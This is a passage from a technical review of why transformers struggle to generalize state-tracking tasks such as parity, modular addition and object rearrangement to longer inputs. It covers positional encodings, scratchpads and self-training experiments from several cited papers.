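Mixing lengths made the task much harder for the transformer. With modulus 5 and the state labelled at every step, it needed 9,200 strings when all had length 20, compared with 2 million when lengths ranged from 2 to 20. Part of this gap arises because only about one string in 19 in the mixed set has a label at position 20. That could account for roughly a 19-fold increase, but the actual increase was more than 200-fold.

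To measure whether one length helps with another, Ebrahimi and colleagues define a sharing factor,

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint,

where N_n is the number of strings needed to learn length n alone and N_joint is the number needed to learn all lengths up to L together. If the model reuses what it learns at one length, N_joint is small and κ is well above 1. A value near 1 suggests a separate solution for each length, and a value below 1 means that the lengths interfere with each other.

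For addition modulo 5, the transformer's κ was about 1 or lower in every format. With a scratchpad it was 0.28, so one model for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as much data as separate models combined. This is probably because the next partial sum in a string of n symbols depends on an input symbol about n places back, a distance that is constant only when all strings have the same length. Copying strings with repeated tokens poses a similar difficulty. The LSTM and a second recurrent network had κ well above 1 with final-answer supervision and with state labels, but only about 1 with a scratchpad. Results for tracking five rearranged objects showed the same pattern.

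The sharing factor also matched the results on longer inputs. At twice the maximum training length, the transformers were at chance in practically every setting, while the LSTMs trained with state labels were perfect for every modulus up to 15. The transformer is based on GPT-2, which has a separate learned vector for each position, so unfamiliar positions may have contributed to the failures at double the length, but they can't explain the amount of data needed at the training lengths.

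### Where the explanations disagree

These results suggest three explanations for the failures. The task may lack a short program, it may be beyond what circuits of limited depth can compute, or transformers may not share what they learn across lengths. The first and third explanations both predict difficulty with parity and modular addition, so other tasks are needed to tell them apart.

Circuit limits are the easiest to test. Every finite-state language and algorithmic problem that Huang and colleagues tested lies in TC0, so the conjectured limit on constant-depth transformers predicts no failures among them. They also compared their results with whether each task is in AC0, a smaller class of constant-depth circuits without majority gates, and whether it is star-free. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes star-free tasks as those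 whose updates only write values, as the switch's do. A parity update instead flips the old value.

| Task | Star-free | In AC0 | C-RASP program | Worked at 101–150 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More ones than zeros | not a finite-state task | no | yes | yes |
| One kind of bracket, up to 12 deep | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Identical symbols, even length | no | yes | yes, using positions | yes |
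| Switch | yes | yes | no | no |
| Parity | no | no | no | no |

The transformers failed on the switch, even though it is in AC0 and star-free. They succeeded on majority, which is outside AC0, and on even length, which isn't star-free. Only whether a task has a C-RASP program matches all five results.

Tracking three objects as they are rearranged is in TC0, and tracking five is thought not to be, so comparing the two tasks is a second test of circuit limits. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which each model's accuracy fell below 98%. With both three and five objects, this length was close to the 100 operations used in training. The difference in circuit class doesn't predict this similarity.

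Models that only combined operations in pairs (the associative algorithm) generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than models with an early odd-or-even, or parity, stage (the parity-associative algorithm). The parity-associative models still got parity right at lengths where they got the full arrangement wrong, so the parity stage was not what failed first. A lack of layers is also an unlikely cause, because combining 200 operations in pairs takes only one more layer than combining 100.

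The evidence that transformers learn a separate solution for each length comes from tasks that have no C-RASP program. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested modular addition and rearranged objects, which are both at least as hard as parity to express in C-RASP. Their results therefore can't show whether transformers learn each length separately in general or only when no single program covers all lengths. The successes on counting, copying unique tokens and the 13 languages suggest that it happens only when no such program exists, since a transformer that learned every length separately should have failed on those tasks too.

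Measuring the sharing factor κ on the majority problem, where transformers generalize to longer inputs, would be a direct test. If the missing program is the cause of failure on other tasks, κ should be well above 1 on majority, as it is for recurrent networks on modular addition. A value near 1 would mean that transformers can generalize to longer inputs without sharing much between the lengths they train on.

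The short-program account doesn't explain how much data a task needs. Neither addition modulo 2 nor addition modulo 5 has a short program, but with state labels and lengths of up to 20, the transformer needed about 1,000 times as many strings for modulo 5. Circuit classes don't explain this gap either, because both tasks are in TC0.

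## Changing how positions are encoded

When a transformer fails on longer inputs, position is the first suspected cause, because longer inputs contain positions and distances between tokens that training didn't cover. This is also easy to test, since researchers can change the positional encoding and keep the rest of the network. For example, shifting the positions during training greatly improved the parity models of Liu and colleagues but did not fully fix them.

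### What each encoding does to attention

Each attention head computes a query vector and a key vector at every position. The score between position t and an earlier position i is the dot product of the query at t and the key at i. The head exponentiates and normalizes the scores to get its weights. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) describes the common encodings by how each one changes this score.

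An absolute encoding adds a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer, so each attention score depends on both the content and the positions of the two tokens. In the learned version, training sets a separate vector for each position, and the vectors past the training length keep their random starting values. The sinusoidal version uses a formula to compute a vector for any position, including those not seen in training.

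A relative encoding depends only on the distance between two tokens. The version in Google's T5 language model divides distances into 32 ranges and adds one learned number to the attention score, depending on the range. The ranges get wider as the distance grows, and a single number covers everything from 128 up. A distance that did not appear in training therefore often falls in a range that training covered.

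*Train Short, Test Long* (2021) introduced ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the token's distance. With eight heads, the penalty per token ranges from 1/2 in the steepest head to 1/256 in the flattest. A token 20 places back gets about 1/22,000 of the weight of an equal match at the current position in the steepest head, and 92% in the flattest. At 500 places, even the flattest head gives it only 14%. This suits tasks that depend on recent tokens, but a head that counts ones must give every bit the same weight.

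Rotary encoding, which most recent language models use, rotates the query and the key by angles proportional to their positions. Because both vectors rotate, position affects the attention score only through the difference between the two positions.

The simplest option is to use no positional encoding. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that a GPT-style model can then recover exact positions, using a head that spreads its attention evenly over the tokens so far and reads a mark on the first token. At position t the result is 1/t, which the MLP can convert into t. The conversion gets harder at later positions, since 1/10 and 1/11 differ by 0.009 but 1/100 and 1/101 differ by only 0.0001.

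### Fifteen tasks at up to 500 symbols

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, built the benchmark on which much of this work rests. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, using strings of 1 to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Finite automata can solve four of the tasks:

- Even pairs asks whether the number of places where the symbol changes is even, which is the same as asking whether the first and last symbols match.
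- Parity is the familiar two-state task.
- Modular arithmetic asks for the value modulo 5 of an expression such as 1 + 2 − 4.
- Cycle navigation asks where a walker on a ring of five cells ends up after a series of moves forward, moves back and pauses.

The models had to give only the final answer. The transformer had five layers, and each position could attend to the whole string, including later symbols. Delétang and colleagues tried it with no encoding and with sinusoidal, rotary, ALiBi and relative encodings, and reported the best result. The relative encoding came from Transformer-XL and differs in detail from T5's. Each score is the accuracy averaged over all the longer lengths, for the best of ten random starts.

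A plain recurrent network and an LSTM scored 100% on all four tasks. The transformer scored 96.4% on even pairs, but was close to chance on parity (52.0%, where guessing gives 50%) and modular arithmetic (24.2%, where guessing gives 20%). It scored 61.9% on cycle navigation, well above the 20% expected from guessing but far from solving the task.

The recurrent network solved parity step by step. Its hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far and the latest symbol, and nothing in the computation grew with the length of the string.

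Delétang and colleagues suspected that positional encodings caused the failure on longer inputs. On string reversal, they compared the transformer's first-layer activations at different lengths. The activations for strings of 50 symbols resembled those for 40, but those for 150 were completely different. Positional encodings could plausibly explain the failure on string reversal, where order is essential. They can't fully explain the failure on parity, because the transformer without any encoding failed on parity too.

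### Sampling positions at random

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, tested the suspicion on the same benchmark. Their method keeps any of the encodings above and changes the position numbers that go into it. At each training step, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a string length n between 1 and 40.
2. Draw n different whole numbers between 1 and 2,048.
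3. Sort them and assign them to the tokens in order, using the same numbers for every string in the batch.

The string 1011 might get the positions 212, 640, 1377 and 1902. With relative encodings, the distance between the last two tokens would be 525 instead of 1. Test strings get their positions the same way, so a string of 500 symbols gets 500 sorted numbers from the range used in training. These numbers no longer show a token's exact position, but they preserve the order of the tokens.

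The table gives the best accuracy in percent over ten random starts and three learning rates, again averaged over lengths 41 to 500.

| Task | Chance | No encoding | Relative | Relative, randomized | Rotary | Rotary, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | 50 | 50.4 | 96.4 | 100.0 | 51.0 | 100.0 |
| Parity | 50 | 51.9 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 51.3 | 52.3 |
| Modular arithmetic | 20 | 20.1 | 21.8 | 28.1 | 21.6 | 25.5 |
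| Cycle navigation | 20 | 61.9 | 23.0 | 58.8 | 23.6 | 73.6 |

Even pairs was the only automaton task that the randomized models solved. Randomizing the positions raised accuracy with rotary encoding from chance to 100%. The model only has to find and compare the first and last symbols, so it needs only the order of the positions. Several tasks that finite automata cannot solve improved for a similar reason. Accuracy on reversing a string rose from 62.3% with the best ordinary encoding to 95.1% with the randomized relative one, and accuracy on finding a hidden symbol in a repeated string rose from 56.5% to 100%. Across all 15 tasks, the average gain was 12 percentage points.

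Scores on parity stayed at chance with every encoding, randomized or not, and the best score on modular arithmetic was 28.1%. Randomization removed unfamiliar positions, so they can't be the cause of these failures.

The result for cycle navigation is harder to interpret. The answer doesn't depend on the order of the moves, so a positional encoding can only hurt, and most ordinary encodings brought the score close to chance. Randomization mainly undid that harm. Ruoss and colleagues also tried randomized sinusoidal positions without sorting them, which removes all information about order. The score on even pairs fell from 100% to 50.4%, while the score on cycle navigation barely changed, at 59.3% against 59.0%. The high score for randomized rotary encoding also comes from a lucky run, since the average over random starts was 52.9%, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points.

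Cycle navigation may transfer better than parity because its running total grows slowly. If the three moves are equally likely, steps forward and back mostly cancel, and after 500 moves the total is typically about 18 steps from zero. Training strings of 40 moves can reach that total, though few do. A random string of 500 bits has about 250 ones, which is more than any training string can contain.

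The method requires choosing the range of positions before training, and the range must exceed the length of the longest test string. Ruoss and colleagues varied the upper limit from 1,024 to 8,192 on two tasks and found that it made little difference. They expect a much larger limit to hurt, because training would then cover too few of the positions. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, replace the whole-number positions with random continuous values and report gains with sinusoidal, rotary and ALiBi encodings.

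Even with randomized positions, the spacing between positions shrinks as inputs get longer. Forty positions drawn from 2,048 are about 50 apart on average, while 500 are about 4 apart. Each position value is familiar from training, but the closer spacing is not. Longer inputs also make attention select from more tokens, and Ruoss and colleagues identify its weaker focus on long strings as a separate cause of failure.

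### Ten tasks in GPT-style models

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared position encodings in models that attend only to earlier tokens, as GPT models do. They trained networks with about 107 million weights from scratch on ten tasks, including copying, sorting, addition, parity and sums modulo 10. In the tasks they generated themselves, training problems had up to 20 items and test problems up to 40. They scored answers by exact match.

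Nearly every model was almost perfect at the training lengths. At longer lengths, models without positional encoding ranked best on average, matching or beating those with T5's relative encoding. ALiBi came in the middle, and the sinusoidal and rotary encodings did poorly. The models without positional encoding also had the attention patterns closest to those of the T5 models, which suggests they had learned to use distances.

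This seems to contradict the benchmark of Delétang and colleagues, where a transformer without positional encoding scored 50.4% on even pairs. But in that benchmark each position could attend to the whole string, so a model without encoding had no information about order. A GPT-style model gets that information because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

An encoding can get the same average rank whether it solved a task or only failed it slightly less badly than the others. The comparison also put absolute encodings at a disadvantage, as Huang and colleagues point out, because training covered only the first part of the range of positions. In their own experiments, where training covered all the positions, absolute encodings did better than no positional encoding. They also argue that a signal of 1/t supports fewer uses of position than an explicit encoding does.

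Removing the position encoding also reduces larger models' errors on longer texts, but does not eliminate them. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained three models with about a billion weights on program code, in stretches of 1,024 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. The rotary model's perplexity rose sharply on longer texts, while the ALiBi model and the model without position encoding still predicted well up to almost twice the training length. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reports much the same for a model with 1.1 billion weights, trained on 2,048 tokens.

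### Right positions, wrong answers

Suppose a parity model handles positions perfectly. Its attention layer computes the exact number of ones in a string of any length, and its MLP looks up the answer in the table from the counting shortcut, which has entries for 0 to 40 ones and outputs 0 for anything higher. On a 60-bit string with 45 ones, the right answer is 1 because 45 is odd, but the model outputs 0 because the table has no entry for 45. On a 60-bit string with 31 ones, the same model correctly outputs 1. Both strings use the same 60 positions, so the error comes from the count alone.

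On the benchmark, such a model would be right on most strings of up to about 80 bits and effectively guess on longer ones. Its average accuracy over lengths 41 to 500 would be about 54%. If the model's table were reliable only for counts up to 30, which is about the most ones a random 40-bit string normally has, the average would be about 52%. The parity scores in the table above are in this range. They don't prove that the models counted, since a model that fails for any other reason also scores close to 50%.

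Having too few layers causes a different error. Take a six-layer network that combines swaps in pairs, so that the last position holds the joint effect of the last 64 swaps. Its positional encoding is again perfect, so each layer reads from the right place. The input has 65 swaps. The first exchanges the objects in the first and second places, and the other 64 all exchange those in the fourth and fifth places. An even number of identical swaps cancels out, so ABCDE should end as BACDE. The network misses the first swap and answers ABCDE. It needs a seventh layer to include that swap, and no positional encoding of the kinds described so far can add one.

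### Encodings that accumulate the input

Rotary encoding can be described as a fixed rotation that acts once for every token between the key and the query. *PaTH Attention* (2025), from researchers at MIT, Stanford, Microsoft and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, replaces the fixed rotation with a matrix that depends on the input. The score between position i and an earlier position j is

k_jᵀ H_{j+1} H_{j+2} ⋯ H_i q_i, with H_t = I − β_t w_t w_tᵀ,

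where k_j is the key, q_i is the query and I is the matrix that changes nothing. The network computes the direction w_t, a vector of length 1, and the strength β_t, a number between 0 and 2, from the input at position t. H_t multiplies the part of a vector that lies along w_t by 1 − β_t and leaves the rest alone. A strength of 0 therefore has no effect, a strength of 1 erases that part, and a strength of 2 flips its sign.

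Flipping a sign is enough to compute parity. Every 1 gets strength 2 and every 0 gets strength 0, with the same direction w for both. If the first token's key and the current query both point along w, each 1 between them flips the sign of the score. For 1011, the sign flips three times and ends up negative, which means odd. The score has only two possible values, whether the string has 3 ones or 301, so the network doesn't need a table of counts.

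This works exactly only when the strength is 2, but the formula for β_t keeps it strictly below 2. With a strength of 1.98, each 1 multiplies the score by −0.98, so the signal shrinks to 36% of its size after 50 ones and to 0.6% after 250. *PaTH Attention* also reports that rounding in a common 16-bit number format can make the product grow without limit, so training has to cap the strength below 2. Longer inputs can therefore still cause errors, but these build up gradually with the number of ones and don't depend on which counts occurred in training.

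The same matrices can also swap two coordinates. This happens when w_t is 1/√2 at one coordinate, −1/√2 at the other and zero elsewhere, and the strength is 2. A product of such matrices can track the order of five objects. *PaTH Attention* proves that one layer with two heads, and precision that grows only logarithmically with length, can solve a problem that is among the hardest in NC1. An ordinary constant-depth transformer can't do that unless TC0 = NC1.

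Two of the paper's experiments test state tracking. The first is a version of the switch task, in which the model must recall the last bit written while ignoring distractors. On test data similar to the training data, models with one layer and two heads had an error rate of 6.9% with rotary encoding and 0% with PaTH. When the share of distractors was raised to 98%, which changed the input statistics but not the length, the error rates were 40.3% with rotary encoding and 0.0001% with PaTH. In the second experiment, the model must decide whether a sequence of even rearrangements of five objects leaves them in their original order. PaTH needed fewer layers than the other encodings to pass 90% accuracy.

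*PaTH Attention* tests longer inputs with language models of about 760 million weights, trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. The rotary model's perplexity worsened abruptly past that length, while the PaTH model's stayed stable up to about 32,000 tokens and then rose gradually. Kazemnejad and colleagues warn that perplexity can overstate how well a model handles longer inputs, because much of ordinary text can be predicted from nearby words alone. On RULER, a set of tasks that require finding and tracking information in long texts, PaTH's average score fell from 44.6 at 4,000 tokens to 18.7 at 16,000, while the rotary model's fell from 35.7 to 0.

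### Encoding or recurrence

A standard positional encoding gives the same values for every input of the same length. PaTH's encoding is a product of matrices, one per token, so unless all the tokens are alike, it depends on which tokens occurred and in what order, as an automaton's state does. During text generation, PaTH works step by step, multiplying all the stored keys by each new token's matrix. Each matrix depends only on the input, not on the result so far, so during training the network can combine the matrices in blocks instead of one at a time.

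*PaTH Attention* derives the method from DeltaNet, a recurrent network that updates a matrix with each token using the same kind of H_t. When DeltaNet's output is written as a sum over earlier tokens, it contains the same product that PaTH exponentiates and normalizes, as attention does. PaTH serves as a positional encoding in the network, but it computes a recurrence along the sequence, so its success on state tracking is evidence for recurrence more than for better positional encoding.

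*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* compares transformers with GDN, a recurrent model that adds gating to DeltaNet. GDN generalized perfectly to longer inputs on three of the four classes of tasks, including the class that contains parity, and partially on the hardest class, which includes tracking five objects. The transformers failed on longer inputs in those three classes and did not fully learn the hardest one even at the training lengths.

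A recurrence can also encode position. *Sessa* (2026) combines attention with a feedback path along the sequence. The feedback path has no positional encoding, but the paper proves that it can generate a separate signal for each position.

The kind of matrix such a method uses limits which automata it can follow. A PaTH matrix has the same effect every time the same input recurs, and it only stretches, shrinks or flips vectors along one direction. Repeating it can return a vector to its starting point after two steps, as parity requires, but not after five, as counting modulo 5 requires. *PaTH Attention* notes that a single reflection can't express a rotation and suggests using several per token. Mamba-3, a recurrent network, uses rotations. *3D Point Tracking with State Space Models* (2026) describes Mamba-3's update as a rotary encoding whose angle grows by a learned amount with each token.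 Rotating a vector by 72 degrees per step would return it to its starting point after five steps. But rotations in a plane add up to the same angle in any order, so they can't by themselves track five objects as swaps rearrange them.

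## Writing out the intermediate states

A transformer can also compute step by step, without any change to its layers, by writing each intermediate state as a token before it works out the next one. Researchers call these written states a scratchpad, or chain of thought. Liu and colleagues got perfect accuracy this way on strings about three times as long as those in training. In 2026, another group had a language model write out the order of five objects after every swap. Its accuracy fell from 100% at the longest training length to chance at eight times that length. The results probably differ because the two models find the next input to process in different ways.

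### One pass per operation

A transformer generates text one token at a time, running all its layers for each token and adding that token to its input before generating the next. An eight-layer network that writes 40 states, one token each, therefore runs 320 layers in sequence, and each further state adds eight more. Writing out the states lets the amount of sequential computation grow with the input while the number of layers in the network stays fixed.

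A model that writes out each state only has to apply the transition rule once per pass. For 1011, a parity model writes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last state is the answer. It never counts the ones, so it doesn't face unfamiliar counts on longer strings. Writing out the states also gets around the conjectured limit on constant-depth transformers, because that limit applies to a single pass. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen et al., 2025) cites earlier proofs that a constant-depth transformer can solve some of the hardest problems in NC1 if it writes a number of steps proportional to the input length.

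### Finding the next bit

To write a new state, the model needs the previous state and the next unread bit. The previous state is easy to find because it is always the latest token, but the location of the next bit depends on the layout of the text.

Suppose the whole string comes first, followed by an equals sign and the trace: 1 0 1 1 = 1 1 0 1. At the equals sign, the model must read the first bit, which is four places back. After writing the first state, it must read the second bit, which is also four places back. The distance equals the length of the string throughout the trace. A model trained on strings of up to 40 bits has looked back at most 40 places, but a string of 64 bits requires it to look back 64 places at every step.

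The model can't find the bit by its content either, because half the bits in a typical string have the same value. It could count the states written so far and look up the bit at the next position, but that requires the kind of index arithmetic that transformers struggle to extend to longer inputs.

When the scratchpad comes after the input, writing the trace is as hard as copying the string. Two neighbouring states differ exactly when the bit between them is 1, so a correct trace encodes the whole input. The same is true of swaps, since the orders before and after a swap show which two places changed. Copying strings with repeated tokens is one of the tasks that fixed-depth transformers fail to generalize to longer inputs. This kind of scratchpad therefore removes the need to count but requires the model to copy.

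Other layouts make the lookup easier:

| Layout | Text for 1011 | Where the next bit is | What changes on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace after the input | 1 0 1 1 = 1 1 0 1 | As many places back as the string has bits | The distance |
| Bits and states interleaved | 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 | At the latest token | Only the amount of text to ignore |
| Named steps | b = flip a, c = keep b, d = flip c, e = flip d; a = 0, b = 1, c = 1, d = 0, e = 1 | In the clause that uses the latest name | The number of other clauses |

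Under Zhou and colleagues' RASP-L measure, a scratchpad should help if computing each next token takes a shorter program than computing the answer directly, and it can hurt if the steps are harder to program than the answer.

### Interleaved states with a bias toward recent tokens

Liu and colleagues used the interleaved layout. They fed the model the first input, the first state, the second input, the second state and so on, and trained it to predict each state at the position of the input just before it. During training, the model received the correct earlier states. At test time, it predicted the states one after another, using its own earlier predictions.

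This layout allows a step-by-step solution but doesn't force the network to use it. All the bits are still in the text, so the network can compute the parity with the same parallel shortcut as before, without using the written states. In the experiments, the scratchpad alone did not improve results on longer strings.

Liu and colleagues therefore added a bias toward recent tokens to the attention scores, following ALiBi. A network that could attend only to the current input and the latest state would have to apply the transition rule, because it would have no other information. The bias is a softer version of that restriction.

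The bias also helps with length because it keeps most of a head's attention on the latest tokens, however long the string is. Suppose a head subtracts 1/2 from the score for each token of distance, the steepest of ALiBi's usual penalties, and all tokens would otherwise score equally. The two latest tokens then get 63% of its attention, whether the string has 40 bits or 128. Without the penalty, the head would spread its attention evenly over all the earlier bits and states, so the two latest tokens would get 2.5% at the end of a 40-bit string and 0.8% at the end of a 128-bit string.

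With the scratchpad and the bias, transformers trained at length 40 were perfect on parity and nested brackets at every test length up to 128. They also stayed accurate when the share of ones changed, a test that ordinary transformers had failed. Liu and colleagues don't expect the bias to help without a scratchpad, because parity depends equally on every bit, however far back.

The interleaved layout suits inputs that arrive one at a time. If a problem lists all its operations first, as written questions usually do, the text has to be rearranged. A model that did this itself would have to copy each operation into place, which brings back the lookup that the layout avoids.

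### Fine-tuning and few-shot prompts in 2022

Anil, Wu and colleagues had found earlier, in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), that scratchpads don't guarantee success on longer inputs. They took four LaMDA models, which Google had already trained on ordinary text, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on parity strings of 10 to 21 bits. The models had 244 million to 64 billion weights and were tested on strings of 3 to 40 bits. Without a scratchpad, they failed on strings longer than those in training, and model size made little difference.

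One of their experiments supports the counting explanation more directly than the length test does. Every string had 30 bits, so no position was new in testing, but the number of ones ranged from 10 to 20 in training and from 1 to 30 in testing. The models were perfect on strings with 10 to 20 ones and no better than chance on the rest. They tended to give the same answer for every string with fewer than 10 ones, and likewise for every string with more than 20, so their accuracy alternated between about 0% and 100% as the number of ones changed.

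Models fine-tuned with a scratchpad were also accurate at the training lengths and poor beyond them. Anil and colleagues tested two possible causes. LaMDA uses T5's relative encoding, so training on short strings might leave the parameters for long distances untrained. The models also learn when to end their output, and might end it too early on a long string. To remove both problems, they padded the bits and the scratchpad with dummy tokens, so that all examples had the same number of tokens and the bit needed at each step always fell in the same distance range. This helped, but significant errors remained on longer strings.

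On strings longer than those in training, the models made errors even in the early steps of the trace, although they had written just as many steps correctly on shorter strings. A model that found each bit by looking back a learned distance would fail in this way, because the trace comes after the input and a longer string changes the required distance for every step. A model that found each bit by its number would still get the early steps right. Anil and colleagues conclude that the main cause is distractors, the tokens that a given step should ignore.

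Few-shot prompts, which put several solved examples in the text before the new problem, worked better. With a scratchpad and no fine-tuning, they gave nontrivial accuracy at the lengths of the examples and at longer ones, and larger models did better. Adding fine-tuning brought accuracy close to perfect at the example lengths and, on some tasks, at longer ones too.

The pattern of errors also changed. In a model with 128 billion weights, fine-tuned on few-shot prompts for a coin-flip version of parity, the error rate per step stayed roughly constant along the trace, whereas in models fine-tuned without examples in the prompt, it rose abruptly. Even with a constant error rate, longer traces are less likely to be entirely correct. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, 67% of 40-step traces are entirely correct, compared with 28% of 128-step traces.

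*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) tests the position lookup separately. Its parity models used a scratchpad, trained on strings of 10 to 40 bits, and were tested on strings of up to 200. They also used position coupling, which gives related tokens the same position number, so the model can match a state to the bit it depends on by number at any length. Replacing this scheme made performance on longer strings significantly worse.

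### Lookup by name

Huang, Wen and colleagues study a layout in which positions don't matter. Each operation has its own names, as in the last row of the table above. After writing "c = 1", the model can find the clause that uses c, "d = flip c", by looking for the name. It then applies the flip to the state 1 and writes "d = 0".

Their network has one layer and no positional encoding, and each clause enters as a single vector. Attention has to find two clauses, the latest answer and the matching operation, and the MLP then applies the operation to the state. The researchers prove that gradient descent learns both parts if it trains the MLP first and then the attention. The MLP trains on problems with one operation, where all the text is relevant and evenly spread attention is good enough. The attention weights then train on problems with two operations while the MLP stays frozen. This training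 strengthens the match between equal names more than anything else, because the same name occurs in both relevant clauses.

Longer problems make attention harder but don't change what the MLP has to do. Before the last answer, a problem with L operations has 2L clauses, and all but two are irrelevant. That makes 8 irrelevant clauses for 5 operations and 318 for 160. Suppose each irrelevant clause gets the same small weight before normalization. If the irrelevant clauses together take 1% of the attention at 5 operations, they take 29% at 160. If they take only 0.01% at 5 operations, they take 0.4% at 160. Two models with these different amounts of leakage, or attention to irrelevant clauses, can therefore be equally accurate at the training length but differ greatly on longer problems. Huang, Wen and colleagues use the term "attention concentration" for small leakage.

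How well a model generalizes to longer problems depends on how the operations act on the states. In addition modulo 6, only one operation leads from any given state to any other. For example, only adding 3 leads from 2 to 5. Huang, Wen and colleagues call such actions simply transitive. They prove that, for these actions, training on problems with one and two operations is enough to solve problems with up to about d^c operations, where d is the vocabulary size and c is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1.

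The other case is tracking the place of one object while arbitrary rearrangements move all five. Of the 120 possible rearrangements, 24 move an object from the first place to the second. A model can therefore attend to the wrong clause and still get the right next state, which weakens the training pressure to remove the remaining leakage. The theorem for this case guarantees only that a model solves problems twice as long as those it has learned. It does not prove that the model fails on longer ones, so the evidence for a limit comes from the experiments.

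The number of lucky matches can't explain a large difference by itself, because such matches are almost equally common in the two tasks. With five places, a random rearrangement gives the right next place one time in five. In addition modulo 6, a random clause contains the right number one time in six. The proof also relies on how the MLP represents the two tasks. For rearrangements, the MLP gives much more weight to the operation than to the matching state, which makes it harder to keep attention balanced between the two relevant clauses.

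In the experiments, a one-layer transformer with two heads was trained on problems with five operations. In testing, it had to generate each answer from its own earlier answers, and an example counted as correct only if every answer was right. On addition modulo 6, the model was nearly perfect on up to 160 operations, 32 times the training length. On the rearrangement task, it generalized only to problems a small factor longer than those in training.

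The attention patterns partly agree with the theory. When the researchers raised the number of operations to 10 and 20, attention to the required operation weakened toward the end of the rearrangement problems but stayed fairly even in modular addition. Attention to the latest answer was instead less stable in modular addition than in rearrangement. Huang, Wen and colleagues conjecture that the link to the operation matters more. Shuffling the operation clauses did not disturb the lookup, which confirms that the model found operations by name and not by position.

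### Training on its own longer traces

A model that can handle twice its training length can produce its own training data. Huang, Wen and colleagues first trained the rearrangement model on correct traces of 5 operations. They then had it answer problems with 10 operations and trained on those answers without checking them against the true states. They repeated this at 20 and 40 operations. Each round extended the range, and the final model was nearly perfect on up to 160 operations, matching the model for modular addition.

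They prove that this procedure, which they call recursive self-training, can continue until it reaches the longest problem the vocabulary allows. The proof requires the model to be right at double the length in every round, because its mistakes become labels for the next round.

The number of available names limits the length of a problem, because every state in a problem needs a different name. The names come at random from the whole vocabulary, so the model sees all of them even when its training problems are short. If the model always named its steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, any problem longer than those in training would need names it hadn't trained on.

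### A trace that collapsed on swaps

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the contrary result in *PAR*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, to write out every state while tracking swaps of five objects. This model was a baseline for their own method, which holds the intermediate states in hidden loops. Each operation was one of the ten possible swaps or left the order unchanged. Training covered up to 32 operations, and an answer counted as correct only if all five objects were in the right place.

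| Operations | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 100 | 35.6 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Guessing gives 0.8%, so the model had no useful accuracy left at 256 operations.

A small, constant error rate per step can't produce this decline, so something must have gone wrong on the longer problems that did not happen at 32 operations. The test used 1,024 sequences per length. If all of them were correct at 32 operations, the model made no error in more than 32,000 steps, and its error rate per step was probably below 0.01%. At that rate, about 95% of the traces with 512 operations would still be correct.

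The model also probably doesn't fail because it hasn't learned the swaps, since the transition rule is the same at every length. The theory of Huang, Wen and colleagues doesn't predict the failure either. When the state is the full order of the five objects, at most one swap leads from one state to another, and their theorem links this structure to generalization far beyond the training length. However, the theorem assumes named operations and no positional encoding, and Qwen2.5 uses rotary encoding.

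Wang and colleagues don't describe the layout of the trace and did not test why it failed. The other studies suggest several causes, none of which anyone has tested on this model:

| Possible cause | Evidence from other experiments |
|---|---|
| The next swap is farther back in longer problems | On parity, aligning distances helped Anil and colleagues, and position coupling helped in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* |
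| Attention has no bias toward recent tokens | On parity and brackets, the scratchpad of Liu and colleagues failed on longer strings without the bias |
| More swaps compete for attention | Attention to the needed clause weakened with length in the rearrangement task of Huang, Wen and colleagues |
| The model ends the trace at the wrong point | Anil and colleagues found that errors remained after they fixed the number of tokens |
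| Fine-tuning a language model differs from training a small network from scratch | No experiment here changes only this factor |

The distance to the next swap is the best-supported cause, because it explains both results. Liu and colleagues placed each input right next to the state it changes, so their models never had to search for the input. Adding only the bias toward recent tokens might worsen performance when the trace follows a long list of swaps, since the needed swap is then far back.

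In a second test by Wang and colleagues, the model learned to track rearrangements of up to 16 operations and answer a question about a single box, where guessing gives 20% accuracy. It scored 100% at 16 operations, 12% at 32, 4% at 64 and 0% at 128. A model that always named one of the five objects would rarely score so far below 20%, so the output format probably broke down at long lengths, often leaving no valid answer. This could happen if the trace ended too early, continued past the end, or lost its structure.

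Training the same model on sequences in which each swap is followed by the resulting order would separate most of these causes. If accuracy stayed high at 512 operations, the original model's problem would be finding the next swap or ending the trace. If accuracy still collapsed, the model's handling of positions or the fine-tuning itself would be a better explanation.

### What a scratchpad costs

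A scratchpad gives up the speed that makes shortcuts attractive. A fixed-depth transformer answers a 128-bit parity problem in one pass, while a model with a scratchpad needs 128 sequential passes. Tracking swaps can take even more. With five objects and one token per object, writing the full order after each of 512 swaps takes 2,560 tokens. Training is faster than generation because the correct states are already in the text, so the network can process them all in parallel.

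The training data must also contain the intermediate states. A program that generates parity strings or swaps can record them automatically, but Wang and colleagues point out that most real data don't include them. Recursive self-training reduces the need for these labels, but the rearrangement model still needed correct traces for its first five operations.

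## Growing the training lengths and varying the input statistics

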